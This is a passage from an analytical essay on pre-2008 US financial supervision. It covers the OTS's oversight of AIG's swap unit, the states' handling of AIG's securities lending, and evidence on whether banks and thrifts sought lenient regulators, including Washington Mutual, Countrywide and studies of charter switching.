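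Congress had designed this arrangement for a different kind of company. Finn, the OTS official who defended the agency in 2010, quotes 1967 Senate testimony by John Horne, who chaired the agency that then supervised thrifts. Horne said the public normally had no interest in how a parent used its subsidiary, but a subsidiary full of insured savings was an exception because the parent might drain it. At AIG, the danger was to the parent, from a subsidiary called AIGFP. AIGFP held about a tenth of the group's assets, never did business with the thrift, and had been trading for more than a decade when the OTS arrived.

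OTS examiners nevertheless started with the thrift and worked upwards. The Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress created to monitor the federal rescues, called this a "bottom-up approach" in *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government’s Exit Strategy* (2010). OTS staff told the Panel that, as far as they knew, the agency had never made the legal case for examining an AIG insurer more closely than its state supervisor did.

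### Why no agency policed the swaps market

In May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), chaired by Brooksley Born, published a paper asking whether privately traded derivatives needed more regulation. It invited comments on topics including capital standards for dealers, record-keeping and central clearing, in which a clearing house stands between buyer and seller and collects collateral from both. The paper proposed no rules. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt publicly opposed the inquiry the same day.

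Their main argument was about existing contracts. The law generally required futures to trade on a regulated exchange, so if a court decided that a swap was a future, the side losing money on it might claim that the contract was void and refuse to pay. They feared that the CFTC's questions alone would cast doubt on a market worth trillions of dollars. Born worried about how little anyone knew about that market, and the near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management that September supported her case. A month later, Congress barred the CFTC from writing new rules for these trades until the following spring. In 1999, a working group that included the heads of all four agencies recommended excluding most such trades from the law the CFTC enforced, and the Commodity Futures Modernization Act did so in December 2000.

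The Act excluded derivatives on financial items, including credit risk, when large institutions or wealthy investors traded them with one another off an exchange. It also excluded swaps from the definition of securities. The SEC could still pursue fraud and insider trading in swaps based on securities, but it could not require their registration or write rules in advance to prevent abuse. State laws against gambling and unlicensed betting shops, which might have covered bets on someone else's debt, no longer applied to these contracts.

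AIGFP could therefore sell protection on billions of dollars of CDOs without meeting any market-wide rule on capital or collateral. Eric Dinallo, New York's insurance superintendent, complained that AIGFP had written a form of insurance with far less capital than an insurer would need, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *American International Group* (2009), the record of a hearing that March. If the CFTC had won in 1998, it might have required AIGFP to set money aside for each swap it sold, but no one can know whether it would have done so by 2004, over the objections of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve.

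But the Act still let supervisors ask about swaps at the firms they already examined, as the OCC continued to do at national banks. The Act explains why the CFTC and the SEC said so little about AIGFP's swaps, but not what the OTS did.

### Who else could look inside AIGFP

According to Dinallo (2009), in *New York Insurance Chief Dinallo’s U.S. Senate Testimony on AIG*, AIGFP held no insurance licence, and neither New York nor any other state regulated it. The SEC supervised several AIG companies, but not the parent or AIGFP. From 2006, the companies it supervised included the broker that managed the American part of the securities lending programme.

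The French supervisor's decision to accept the OTS, announced in January 2007, left AIGFP's London office largely outside local supervision. It came too late to explain the swaps, since AIGFP had decided in December 2005 to stop selling protection on deals backed by subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit. At most, European supervisors lost a chance to spot the collateral terms in the months before buyers began to use them.

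The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had no supervisory power over AIG, although it would have to organise any rescue. Its staff were monitoring the company by October 2007, according to Peirce, and in August 2008 they met the OTS's examiner to get basic information about AIG's condition.

### The OTS review of April to July 2007

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) began targeted reviews of AIG's businesses in 2004. In March 2006 it reported to AIG's board weaknesses in AIGFP's stress tests, documentation of complex deals and management of credit risk. OTS examiners reviewed AIGFP again from 23 April to 13 July 2007. A redacted copy of their report, *Targeted Review* (2007), is public.

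The examiners looked especially closely at the swaps and at AIGFP's investment in London City Airport, and reported no specific concerns about either. The swaps covered $467.4 billion of debt in March 2007, up from $360.9 billion a year earlier. Nearly all the risk seemed remote, because AIGFP typically had to pay only after losses had passed through a AAA-rated layer of the CDO or loan pool. The examiners judged the risk to be low, citing the variety of debts in the portfolio and AIGFP's low appetite for risk.

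They also recorded that AIGFP's main systems could not detect the product's "potentially significant risks". The market risk system calculated that the swaps had zero sensitivity to prices, and the credit risk system calculated zero exposure. Both results followed from AIGFP's belief that the chance of loss was "statistically infinitesimal".

AIGFP filled this gap by running a separate simulation for each deal, using harsh assumptions about downgrades and defaults. If a $1 billion pool lost less than $200 million in 99.85 percent of simulated outcomes, AIGFP would insure only the $800 million above that point and expect to pay on 15 of every 10,000 such deals. The examiners described this as more conservative than the rating agencies' method.

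The simulation tested whether defaults would use up the first $200 million, but not what the insured $800 million would sell for if investors panicked. Under many of the swaps on mortgage CDOs, a fall in price alone allowed the buyer to demand collateral. If the insured layer lost 10 percent of its market value and the contract required AIGFP to cover the whole fall, AIGFP would owe $80 million in cash that week, even if every homeowner kept paying. Scott Polakoff, the acting director of the OTS, told the Senate hearing that the CDOs had suffered no actual credit losses by 30 September 2008, two weeks after AIG had needed a rescue.

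The review's scope made this problem easy to miss because it excluded legal and accounting risk, AIGFP's capital, and the treasury function, which manages a firm's cash. The OTS intended to cover some of these subjects in a concurrent examination of the parent. The public text describes collateral mainly as protecting AIGFP from its trading partners. The redacted passages may contain more, but a clear warning about collateral calls would be hard to reconcile with a finding of low risk.

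AIGFP told the examiners that it had $25.2 billion of exposure to subprime mortgages, about a third of it through CDOs built from bonds rated BBB or below. This figure probably understated the danger, because a buyer's claim for collateral depended on the price of the whole CDO and not just its subprime part. At the end of the year, AIGFP had $78.2 billion of swaps on CDOs that mixed subprime mortgages with other debts, and these CDOs caused most of its trouble.

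The examiners wrote that the subprime downturn could make these CDOs perform worse than similarly rated securities had in the past, and they scheduled an in-depth review for 2008. Goldman Sachs made its first demand for collateral, $1.8 billion, on 27 July 2007, two weeks after the examiners finished.

The examiners had some excuse. According to Finn, the rating agencies and AIG's external auditor generally accepted the model's assumptions, and Peirce found that executives at the parent did not know that falling CDO prices could trigger demands for cash. But a supervisor adds little protection if it accepts a firm's model because others have accepted it. emptywheel's *Joe Baca* (2009), a blog post, quotes the journalist Matt Taibbi's account, in which C. K. Lee of the OTS considered the swaps "fairly benign products" because AIG had told him so. The quotation is third-hand, but it matches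 the tone of the review.

Finn also testified that after the review the OTS urged AIG to revisit its modelling assumptions. The review's summary makes only two recommendations, both about measuring and reporting credit exposure. The stronger advice Finn described may have come later in 2007, or may be in a redacted passage.

The OTS could be firm when AIG's thrift was involved. In June 2007, while its examiners were still at AIGFP, it took formal enforcement action over mortgages that an affiliate had arranged for the thrift and required a $128 million reserve to help the borrowers.

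### The downgrade of March 2008

In February 2008 AIG's auditor found a material weakness in how the company valued its swaps, and AIG reported $11.1 billion of unrealised losses on them for the last quarter of 2007. The OTS responded in March by lowering its rating of the parent, which it based on capital, organisational structure, risk management and earnings. It also wrote to AIG's general counsel about the company's risk management failures. AIG drew up a plan to correct them, and the OTS was considering it in August.

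By then a better plan for managing risk could do little about the swaps already sold. AIG could not simply cancel them, and buying protection from someone else would have locked in enormous losses. AIG raised $20 billion in May, but by the end of July AIGFP had handed over $16.5 billion in collateral.

The OTS took its strongest protective step on 16 September, the day of the federal rescue. It barred the thrift from dealing with other AIG companies without the agency's knowledge and consent, restricted payments to the parent and set a minimum level of liquidity. These were sensible protections for the thrift's depositors, but the Congressional Oversight Panel judged the agency's steps as a whole "too little, too late" to deal with AIG's exposure to the housing market.

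### Could the OTS have stopped the swaps?

OTS officials gave different accounts of their own responsibility. Finn maintained in May 2010 that protecting the wider financial system had never been the agency's job. A year earlier, Polakoff had volunteered at the Senate hearing that his agency was responsible for AIGFP, as Digital Insurance's *A Fault in Reg Reform* recounts. Later that month, Representative Jeb Hensarling asked him whether the OTS should have stopped the swaps and the securities lending commitments in 2004. He answered "Yes, sir", according to the transcript in Power Line's *Drama on the Hill* (2009). Consumer Watchdog quotes him as saying that in 2004 the agency "should have taken an entirely different approach".

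The Panel's report states that the OTS, AIG's holding company regulator, "had the power and the duty" to make the company curb its risk. Within two pages, it also states that the swap business fell outside the OTS's regulatory authority, citing a conversation with OTS staff. Elsewhere it describes the OTS as the only regulator with any authority over AIGFP.

By statute, the OTS could examine a thrift's parent and the parent's subsidiaries. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act restricted that power only for companies with a functional regulator. AIGFP had none, so the OTS was entitled to read its swap contracts. The claim that the swaps were outside the OTS's authority can be true only in the sense that the OTS could not write rules for the swaps market.

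Ordering AIGFP to stop selling them was harder. The holding company law let the OTS restrict a parent's activities when it had reasonable cause to believe they posed a "serious risk" to the safety, soundness or stability of the thrift. Finn could argue that AIGFP never met this test, since it had no dealings with the thrift, and the thrift kept operating after AIG's collapse. But "reasonable cause" is a modest standard, and a parent's failure can frighten a thrift's depositors even if no money has passed between the parent and the thrift. Federal banking law also let the OTS issue cease-and-desist orders against unsafe or unsound practices at a thrift's parent or the parent's other subsidiaries. In 2004, AIG might have contested an order against a profitable business with a AAA-rated guarantor, and it is not obvious who would have won.

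The OTS could influence AIG without winning such a case. In March 2008 it downgraded AIG over risk management at the parent, without first having to show that the thrift was in danger. AIG also needed an accepted consolidated supervisor so that its European businesses would not come under a second one. An OTS letter in 2004 or 2005 objecting to the collateral terms would have been awkward to ignore.

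The Panel was therefore mostly right about the agency's power. Its claim about duty is weaker as a reading of the statute, which focuses throughout on the thrift. But Finn testified that examiners looked for the greatest risks to "the overall enterprise and to the thrift", and having accepted that task, the agency could not easily disclaim responsibility for the enterprise later. Finn was also testifying while Congress was considering whether to abolish his agency. Polakoff's admission deserves more weight because it went against the agency's interest, though he too spoke with hindsight, and his regret does not settle what the law allowed.

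### The states and securities lending

State insurance departments had the clearer job of protecting policyholders. Four states took the lead on AIG: Texas for life insurance, Pennsylvania for property and casualty, New York for personal lines and Delaware for specialised cover. A lead state coordinated examinations but had no special legal power over other states. Each state remained responsible for the insurers based there.

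About a dozen of AIG's life insurers put securities into a common pool, which another AIG company lent out in exchange for cash. In December 2005 AIG raised the share of that cash it could invest in asset-backed securities from 66 to 75 percent. New York's insurance regulator noticed the investments in mortgage bonds in mid-2006 but did not object, because the bonds had AAA ratings and seemed easy to sell. Texas's regulator found them in mid-2007, during an examination it had begun with other states in December 2006, and raised the matter with AIG in October 2007.

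The states then demanded monthly reports and worked with AIG on guarantees from the parent and on shrinking the programme gradually, because they did not want the insurers to sell mortgage bonds quickly at a loss. The programme had shrunk from a peak of $76 billion to $58 billion by September 2008, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel. Texas had a plan for a faster exit, but the federal rescue came first. Between 12 and 30 September, borrowers asked for about $24 billion of their cash back.

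Sources disagree about how much credit the states deserve for shrinking the programme. Dinallo told the Senate that his department began reducing it at the start of 2007 and cut it by 25 percent. The Panel reports a reduction of about that size, but Dinallo's date looks wrong. Peirce, whose figures for the programme are higher, shows it growing from $70 billion in August 2007 to $94 billion in October, as AIG lent more securities to raise cash and repay borrowers who were leaving. She found no written record of an order to shrink it, and AIG's chief risk officer did not remember the regulators playing a part. The GAO found that the states had not identified losses before mid-2007. The states probably helped reduce the programme, but only from late 2007, after it had grown while they were beginning to ask questions.

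Dinallo conceded that pooling had made it unclear which state was in charge, since several were "all somewhat responsible". An annual meeting of AIG's main supervisors from the United States and abroad, hosted by the OTS, partly remedied this. At the November 2007 meeting, Texas described the lending programme and its $1 billion of unrealised losses. It then discussed the programme privately with the OTS, which did not follow up with Texas.

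### Would another regulator have helped?

Hester Peirce, who worked for the Senate committee's Republicans at the time of the AIG hearing and later became an SEC commissioner, disagrees with the usual lesson from AIG. She thinks the company needed better risk management, which another regulator would not have supplied. Her best evidence is that AIG's heavily regulated insurers made much the same bet on mortgages as AIGFP, and increased it as AIGFP was pulling back. AIG's credit officers had warned every unit about the housing market, but some chose to carry on. In November 2007 the company's auditor told its managers that the units' different responses seemed to show a failure to evaluate risk across the group.

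Peirce would have let AIG fail. She argues that the rescue protected the company from the market consequences of its mistakes, and that a regulator responsible for watching the whole system could miss the next problem as easily as the OTS and the states missed this one. The Federal Reserve, which took over the job, had also overlooked growing risks before the crisis.

Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke took the opposing view in 2009, saying that AIG had "exploited a huge gap in the regulatory system" and that nobody had overseen AIGFP. Dinallo supported him by playing down the insurers' role. He put the securities lending losses at $17 billion, less than 5 percent of the life insurers' $400 billion of assets, and calculated that they would have remained solvent by about $10 billion without federal help. He argued that without AIGFP there would have been no run on the lending programme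 and no rescue.

The 2007 review shows that Bernanke was wrong to say nobody oversaw AIGFP. Dinallo's percentage also uses the wrong comparison, because an insurer owes most of its assets to policyholders. The life insurers in the programme had $27.1 billion of capital at the end of 2007 and lost $21.3 billion on securities lending in 2008. They still had about $11 billion of capital before federal money arrived, but nearly half of that had come from the parent earlier in the year. Results also varied widely between companies. AIG Annuity Insurance Company in Texas, for example, had $4.9 billion of capital and lost $7.1 billion.

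Dinallo's case is stronger on what caused the rescue. Peirce herself cites David Merkel, an actuary and former AIG employee, who concluded that without AIGFP, some of the life and mortgage insurers would have failed but the group would probably have survived.

Peirce is right about AIG's management, but her conclusion does not follow. Bank and insurance supervisors exist mainly to find bad risk management, so its presence at AIG cannot show that supervision was irrelevant. The market did not discipline AIG while it was building up these positions. Buyers were glad to have a seller with a AAA-rated parent, and AIGFP kept selling swaps on mixed CDOs for most of a year after AIG lost that rating in 2005. Discipline eventually came as a run, in the same week that Lehman Brothers failed, and AIG's managers had no reason to consider the harm a run would do to everyone else. The 400 regulators are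 weak evidence too, since none of them had been told to protect the financial system from AIG.

She also doubts that later reforms would have covered the swaps, because AIGFP's contracts were too specialised for a clearing house. They probably were, but the Dodd-Frank Act, the main reform law of 2010, also provided for collateral on swaps that do not go through a clearing house, which would have been more relevant to AIGFP.

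The Panel criticised the OTS but thought it unlikely that the agency, or a more coherent system, would have prevented risks that AIG's own managers did not understand. That view is more damaging to the case for stronger supervision, but it may be too pessimistic. Examiners did not need to forecast the housing crash to read the collateral clauses and ask what AIG would owe if CDO prices fell by a fifth, though nobody can show that a different agency's examiners would have asked.

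### The gaps in AIG's supervision

A lack of legal authority explains less about AIG than officials claimed in 2009. The Office of Thrift Supervision could examine AIG Financial Products whenever it chose. Authority was missing in the wider swaps market, where Congress had taken it away from the agencies that might have set collateral rules for every dealer.

Knowledge of AIG's exposures was also divided between its supervisors. The OTS had examined the swaps on mixed CDOs, which totalled $78.2 billion at the end of 2007, and Texas knew about the lending programme, which held roughly $50 billion of asset-backed securities. Both agencies attended the November meeting, but neither seems to have added the exposures together or asked what would happen if both sets of trading partners wanted cash in the same week. After that meeting, it is difficult to blame the way Congress had divided the work,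 because the OTS had the missing information and a duty to coordinate.

The mismatched mandate was the most important gap. It helps explain why the OTS used a formal order to protect the thrift's mortgage borrowers but only made recommendations at AIGFP. The same problem was starker in mid-September, when the OTS was sealing off the thrift as state regulators cut off a facility through which the parent had been borrowing from its insurers and demanded repayment. Both actions protected the people those supervisors served, but the states' action left AIG with even less cash.

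A different mandate would not have fixed the poor judgement in the 2007 review. The examiners had access to the contracts, knew that AIGFP's systems showed no risk and suspected that past performance was a bad guide, yet they still called the risk low. This comes close to a failure to act, although they had not grasped what the contracts could cost. By then it was also too late for an objection to prevent the sales. It would have done most good in 2004 and 2005, when AIGFP was still selling swaps on subprime CDOs and the OTS was only beginning its targeted reviews.

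## Did firms choose lenient supervisors, and did it make supervision weaker?

The OTS and the OCC were both funded by fees from the firms they supervised, and a firm that changed its charter to move to another regulator paid its fees there instead. Critics of regulator shopping say this gave agencies a reason to be lenient. Federal Reserve chairman Arthur Burns complained in 1974 that agencies were "sometimes played off against one another". President Obama said in 2009 that firms' freedom to choose their regulator had weakened oversight before the crisis.

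Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, quotes both men and notes that the evidence for their view had been anecdotal. The best-known anecdotes are about thrifts, while most of the statistical work, including his own, is about commercial banks. A firm could also seek a lenient supervisor and not get one, or an agency could be lenient towards firms that never considered leaving.

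### Who paid whom

Washington Mutual, a Seattle thrift with about $300 billion in assets, was by far the largest firm the OTS supervised. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010) put its fees at 12 to 15 percent of the agency's budget, and the Senate investigations subcommittee's *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) put them at $30 million a year or more. Together, these figures imply a total OTS income of roughly $200 million to $250 million. If Washington Mutual had left, the OTS would have had less work, but it would also have had to cut about an eighth of its budget.

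The thrift paid the FDIC, its insurer, much less than it paid the OTS. From 2003 to 2006 it paid the FDIC nothing, because the deposit insurance fund had reached its legal target and the FDIC could not charge firms in the lowest-risk category. Over the next eighteen months the FDIC assessed $216 million in premiums, but a credit from Congress covered all but $51 million. These figures come from *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), a joint review by the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General. The FDIC therefore received less in five and a half years than the OTS collected in two. Yet the FDIC would have borne the losses, and in 2008 it estimated that liquidating Washington Mutual would cost about $41.5 billion, enough to empty the fund.

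Fees also gave banks a reason to switch that had nothing to do with leniency. The OCC funded almost its entire budget from fees, so a national bank bore most of the cost of its own supervision. A state-chartered bank paid only its state department, because the Federal Reserve and the FDIC examined it without charge. Many states advertised their lower fees, and a small bank may have left the OCC only to save money.

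### Why Countrywide moved to the OTS

Countrywide Financial was the largest mortgage lender in the country. It owned a national bank, so the OCC examined the bank while the Federal Reserve supervised the parent. In November 2006 Countrywide announced that it would turn the bank into a thrift, and in March 2007 the OTS took over supervision of both companies. Countrywide said it wanted one supervisor instead of two, and preferred one that specialised in home lending. This was reasonable, because the OCC and the Federal Reserve did duplicate some work and Countrywide's main business was mortgages.

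The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found signs of another motive. A 2006 Countrywide briefing paper described the OTS as a less intrusive supervisor of holding companies than the Federal Reserve. Countrywide's chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, had also told colleagues that pay-option mortgages seemed to trouble the Federal Reserve but not the OTS. These loans, which let a borrower pay less than the interest due and add the rest to the debt, were a large part of Countrywide's business. The OTS and the other agencies had issued joint guidance on such loans in October 2006, so their written standards were much the same, but Countrywide seems to have expected the OTS to enforce them more gently.

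This is good evidence that Countrywide sought a more lenient supervisor, but it does not show that the move led to the company's losses. Countrywide had made most of its worst loans before March 2007, under the OCC and the Federal Reserve, and the market for packaging and selling subprime loans collapsed that summer. Even a strict new supervisor would have had only about four months to act. The possibility of losing Countrywide might have made its old supervisors more hesitant to be strict in earlier years, but there is little public evidence of this.

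### More than 500 findings at Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual is a better test of leniency because the OTS supervised it throughout the boom. Examiners rate banks and thrifts from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on a scale called CAMELS, named after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Regulators consider a firm rated 1 or 2 sound, while a 3 brings closer examination and usually supervisory action.

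The OTS rated Washington Mutual a 2 until February 2008. In 2003, 2004 and 2005, its examiners described the thrift's checks on home loans as less than satisfactory. They warned in 2005 that a strong market might be hiding the risk. In 2007 they noted that 14 full-time staff were overseeing more than 34,000 outside mortgage brokers. Washington Mutual made almost $618 billion of home loans from 2005 to 2007, while examiners kept repeating their criticisms.

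The inspectors general counted 545 examination findings at Washington Mutual between 2003 and 2007, and Senate investigators reported more than 500 serious deficiencies over a five-year period. Neither number means that 500 problems went uncorrected. When the inspectors general asked about 39 criticisms that still looked open in the thrift's tracking system, the OTS produced evidence that 16 had been closed, and another 16 dated only from 2008. For the remaining seven, the OTS had no evidence of their status or said that newer findings had replaced them. The count is better evidence that examiners were looking in the right places. But 18 percent of the criticisms made from 2003 to 2006 were repeats, and the OTS relied on the thrift's own system to track whether problems had been fixed.

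The OTS never took formal enforcement action against Washington Mutual. After the downgrade in February 2008, it asked the thrift's board to pass a resolution, which the thrift's regulatory relations officer drafted. Two OTS regional managers objected that the draft required no specific corrections, but the regional director approved it. The agency then prepared a stronger but still informal agreement, and removed an outside review of the board's oversight from it when Washington Mutual objected. The OTS signed the agreement on 7 September and closed the thrift on 25 September.

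The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* summarised the Senate findings as a case of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The subcommittee had found an email in which OTS director John Reich called Washington Mutual's chief executive "my largest constituent", a phrase he later defended. The remark is embarrassing, but it is weak evidence that money influenced him. Reich (2010), in *Statement of John M. Reich regarding Washington Mutual Bank*, told the subcommittee that he had spent 25 years as a community banker and almost 12 on a senator's staff, and either career might lead someone to talk that way. He had also been vice chairman of the FDIC, the agency with the most to lose if a bank failed.

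Reich's main defence was that Washington Mutual collapsed because depositors ran, not because regulators failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WaMu failed because of run on bank, former regulatory chief says*. Depositors did run that September, and the thrift still met the official standard for being well capitalised on the day it closed. But the inspectors general concluded that, even without the run, losses on its loans would have used up its capital before long.

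### How the OTS held off the FDIC

The FDIC, which insured Washington Mutual's deposits, assigned one examiner to the thrift full-time and separately assessed the danger to its insurance fund. That assessment did not affect the thrift's premium, which depended on its OTS rating and its capital.

| Period | OTS rating (1 best, 5 worst) | FDIC's own assessment (A best, E worst) | Insurance category |
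|---|---|---|---|
| January 2003 to early 2004 | 2 | B | Lowest risk |
| Mid-2004 to March 2007 | 2 | B/C | Lowest risk |
| June to December 2007 | 2 | C | Lowest risk |
| March 2008 | 3 | D | Second-lowest of four |
| June 2008 | 3 | E | Second-lowest of four |

A 2002 agreement between the agencies required the FDIC to ask the OTS before sending more examiners to Washington Mutual. The FDIC had to show that the bank was rated 3 or worse, was short of capital, or was deteriorating materially, and the OTS judged whether it had done so. The inspectors general called this circular, because the FDIC had to show risk to get the access it needed to find out how much risk there was. The OTS could also cite its own favourable rating of the bank as a reason to keep the FDIC out.

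The FDIC asked every year from 2005 to 2008 to take part in the OTS's examinations. In September 2006 the OTS refused, saying the FDIC had expressed no disagreement with its findings. Two months later it allowed the FDIC's assigned examiner to work on site, but only while the OTS team was there. In 2007 it admitted FDIC examiners but didn't let them read the files on home loans, the main source of risk. The state supervisors' association, CSBS (2012), blamed a policy of the FDIC's board, on which the OTS director sat, for limiting the FDIC's powers, and said the OCC and the OTS had heavily influenced that policy.

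The FDIC could also have taken enforcement action itself, but it would first have had to send the OTS a written recommendation and wait 60 days, unless the FDIC's board agreed that the matter was urgent. FDIC officials briefly considered this in 2008 but decided it would be easier to persuade the OTS to lower Washington Mutual's rating. They thought the bank needed another $5 billion in capital and should be rated 4. The OTS agreed to that rating on 18 September, a week before the bank failed.

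The OTS and the FDIC shared a habit of waiting for losses to appear, which explains Washington Mutual's generous ratings better than the OTS's dependence on the bank's fees does. The FDIC had no fees from the bank to protect and its fund was at risk, yet it did not challenge the OTS's rating until 2008, despite its own rising concern. Its examiners thought a 2 was right because borrowers were still paying, and the OTS's examiners gave much the same explanation. This habit does not explain why the OTS tolerated repeated violations for so long or refused to let another agency read loan files. Dependence on fees is a plausible reason for those decisions, though an agency defending its territory might have behaved the same way.

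### IndyMac and Colonial Bank

IndyMac, a California thrift about a tenth of Washington Mutual's size, failed in July 2008 and used up 24 percent of the deposit insurance fund. The Treasury's inspector general later found that an OTS regional director had let IndyMac record $18 million received from its parent in May as though it had arrived by the end of March. This allowed IndyMac to report that it was well capitalised for the first quarter. The director was plainly lenient, but we can't tell why from this act alone. A supervisor might bend the rules to keep a thrift that pays it fees, or because it still hopes to save a failing one.

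Colonial Bank, a commercial bank in Alabama, is the most often cited example of a bank switching supervisors under pressure. It moved from one federal supervisor to another in 1997, took a national charter in 2003, and returned to a state charter in 2008. The OCC was preparing to downgrade the bank when it left in 2008, and believed the OCC's findings had prompted the move. Colonial failed in 2009.

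Rezende also describes two failed banks that gained from switching without obvious favouritism by the OCC. When Vineyard Bank moved from a state to a national charter in 2006, the OCC rated it a 2. An OCC official later said the agency had not known about some of the steps Vineyard's previous supervisors had taken to address its problems. Silverton Bank kept its rating of 2 when it joined the OCC in 2007, although a preliminary examination had found significant weaknesses. The OCC's first full examination came 17 months after the Federal Reserve's last one, although the limit was 12 months, and produced a rating of 5. Changing supervisors can lose information and delay examinations even when neither agency intends to be lenient.

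### Do banks get better ratings after they switch?

Simply comparing ratings cannot answer this question, because supervisors are supposed to turn away weak applicants. Banks that switch should therefore be sounder on average, and may deserve their good ratings. Rezende tried to address this problem by using the fees that the OCC and the states charged. He studied on-site examinations from 1993 to 2012 of commercial banks with $20 million to $500 million in assets, and did not include thrifts.

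Fee schedules have irregular steps. In 2012, for example, New York's fees jumped when a bank reached $50 million in assets, so a bank with $51 million had a stronger financial reason to leave the state system than a similar bank with $49 million. If higher fees lead some banks to switch and their ratings then improve, hidden strengths are less likely to be the reason. Actual fees can depend on a bank's rating, so Rezende calculated what each bank would have paid based on its size alone.

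His main model has two equations. One predicts whether a bank switches, using the fees and the bank's accounts. The other predicts whether it receives a poor rating of 3, 4 or 5, using its accounts and whether it switched. Because weak banks may be more eager to switch, the model allows the unexplained parts of the two equations to be correlated.

| Direction of switch | Poor ratings among banks that stayed | Estimate after switching, without the fee method | Estimate with the fee method |
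|---|---|---|---|
| National to state | 12% | 5% | Close to 0% |
| State to national | 13% | 4% | Close to 0% |

The last column is less reliable than it looks. Rezende found that the estimates barely changed when he used different fees, and concluded that most of the difference between the methods came from their mathematical form. The fees help make the estimates more precise, but a reader who doubts the model's assumptions has little reason to rely on the figure of zero. Rezende also had to apply state fee schedules from 2013 to the whole period. When he used the full scale from 1 to 5, moving to a national charter appeared to make ratings slightly worse, partly because banks rated 1 often dropped to 2. The safest conclusion is that switching made a poor rating less likely, by an uncertain amount.

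The improvement in both directions may mean that agencies were generous to newcomers, or that each bank found the supervisor that judged its business more kindly. This pattern would not arise just because one agency was softer overall, or just because the agencies feared losing banks they already supervised.

Rezende also found that, among banks rated 1 at the end of 2006, those that had switched charters in the previous four years were about three times as likely to fail by 2012 as those that had not. Among banks rated 2, switchers were about 50 percent more likely to fail. A separate estimate, adjusted for ratings and other differences, put the annual chance of failure at 0.74 percent for recent switchers and 0.27 percent for other banks. This suggests that a good rating meant less when a bank had recently switched. Banks planning to take more risk may also have been more inclined to switch,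 so these results do not show that switching caused failures.

In a 2003 paper, Richard Rosen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found that banks generally earned more after changing regulators, without a clear increase in risk. This is what one would expect if some banks were moving to agencies that understood their business better. His later work, which covered commercial banks from 1977 to 2003, found that those that switched after 1991 failed more often. He warned that switching may not have caused the failures, because the banks may have differed in other ways. Most switches never led to a crisis, and many followed a merger with a bank that had a different charter.

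### When banks cannot choose their examiner

Another approach is to study banks that cannot choose which agency examines them next. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have alternated at many state-chartered commercial banks, every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) used this rotation to compare how the agencies rated the same bank. Its records run from 1996 to early 2011 and mostly cover small banks with a rating of 1 or 2. The rotation did not cover thrifts or national banks.

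Federal examiners lowered ratings about twice as often as state examiners did. Banks under federal examination also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits, so the difference in strictness affected more than ratings. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, but this is weaker evidence because the states differed in many other ways.

CSBS replied for the state supervisors in March 2012 and made some reasonable objections. It pointed out that state and federal examiners talk throughout, share their conclusions and often visit banks together, so a rating seldom reflects one agency's judgment alone. It argued that the harsher rating is not necessarily right, since a state examiner may know the local economy better. It also noted that 86 percent of the observations in one important table came from banks that alternated between a state and the FDIC, and that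 the FDIC was quicker both to upgrade and to downgrade these banks.

The point about cooperation is not a good defense of the states. If examiners settled ratings together, it should matter little whose turn it was, and a twofold difference would be harder to find. CSBS made a stronger argument when it said that a stricter rating is not necessarily a more accurate one. It also objected to Washington Mutual as an opening example, since no state had supervised it.

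The 2012 version suggested that some states might be lenient because they depended on fees. It suggested this because the gap between federal and state downgrades grew with the size of the bank, and larger banks pay higher fees. CSBS called this insulting. The published version, *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014), kept the main result but found no support for self-interest as the reason for the states' leniency. It connected the leniency instead to the weight that examiners gave to local economic conditions and, to some extent, to differences in resources.

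This study gives the strongest evidence that a bank could gain by choosing its supervisor, because it found that agencies applied identical rules with different severity. It does not show how many banks chose a supervisor for that reason. It is also evidence against the idea that fees explain most of the difference.

### What happened when the OTS closed

Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. In July 2011 the OCC and the FDIC took over supervision of its thrifts, regardless of the thrifts' condition or wishes. At the time thrifts made up about a tenth of American deposit-taking institutions and held 8.5 percent of deposits. *The Death of a Regulator* (Granja and Leuz 2017, revised 2024), a working paper, compares these thrifts with commercial banks whose supervisors had not changed. It is the only one of these statistical studies that covers thrifts the OTS had supervised.

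After the transfer, the former OTS thrifts recognised more losses on their loans. Their new supervisors were more likely to demand better risk ratings, stress tests and information about borrowers, and sometimes questioned whether senior managers were qualified. More directors and executives left the thrifts. The OTS had evidently been accepting practices that the new supervisors would not accept.

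Granja and Leuz found that under stricter supervision, thrifts' lending to small businesses rose by about 10 percent on average, relative to other banks lending in the same county and year. Lending might have fallen instead, because a thrift that admits to losses has less capital. The increase came from well-capitalised thrifts, especially those that had changed their management practices, while thrifts with below-average capital lent less. Profits relative to assets did not rise, perhaps because better systems and more staff cost as much as the new loans brought in. This may be why the thrifts had not made the changes on their own.

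The data do not show who borrowed the money or whether those loans were repaid, so the economists had to use each thrift's overall rate of late payments to check that it was not simply taking more risk. The transfer also came after the crisis, when most of the surviving thrifts had recovered. A strict supervisor in 2006 would have faced a very different group of firms, many making good profits from bad loans. If the OTS had survived, it might also have become stricter after so much public criticism.

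The result also complicates the argument about fees, because the OCC, which took over many of the thrifts, relied on fees too. If fee income had been enough to make a supervisor lenient, replacing the OTS with the OCC should have made little difference. The OTS's focus on a narrow industry, its dependence on a few large thrifts and its ideas about how to supervise probably mattered as well, but a study of the transfer cannot separate their effects.

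### The OCC's override of state lending laws

An agency can also make its charter attractive by changing the rules that come with it. Around 2000, states began passing predatory-lending laws, which restricted features such as large penalties for repaying a mortgage early. In January 2004 the OCC declared that these laws did not apply to national banks or their operating subsidiaries. The OTS had claimed a similar exemption for thrifts since 1996. Mortgage companies with state licences still had to obey the state laws.

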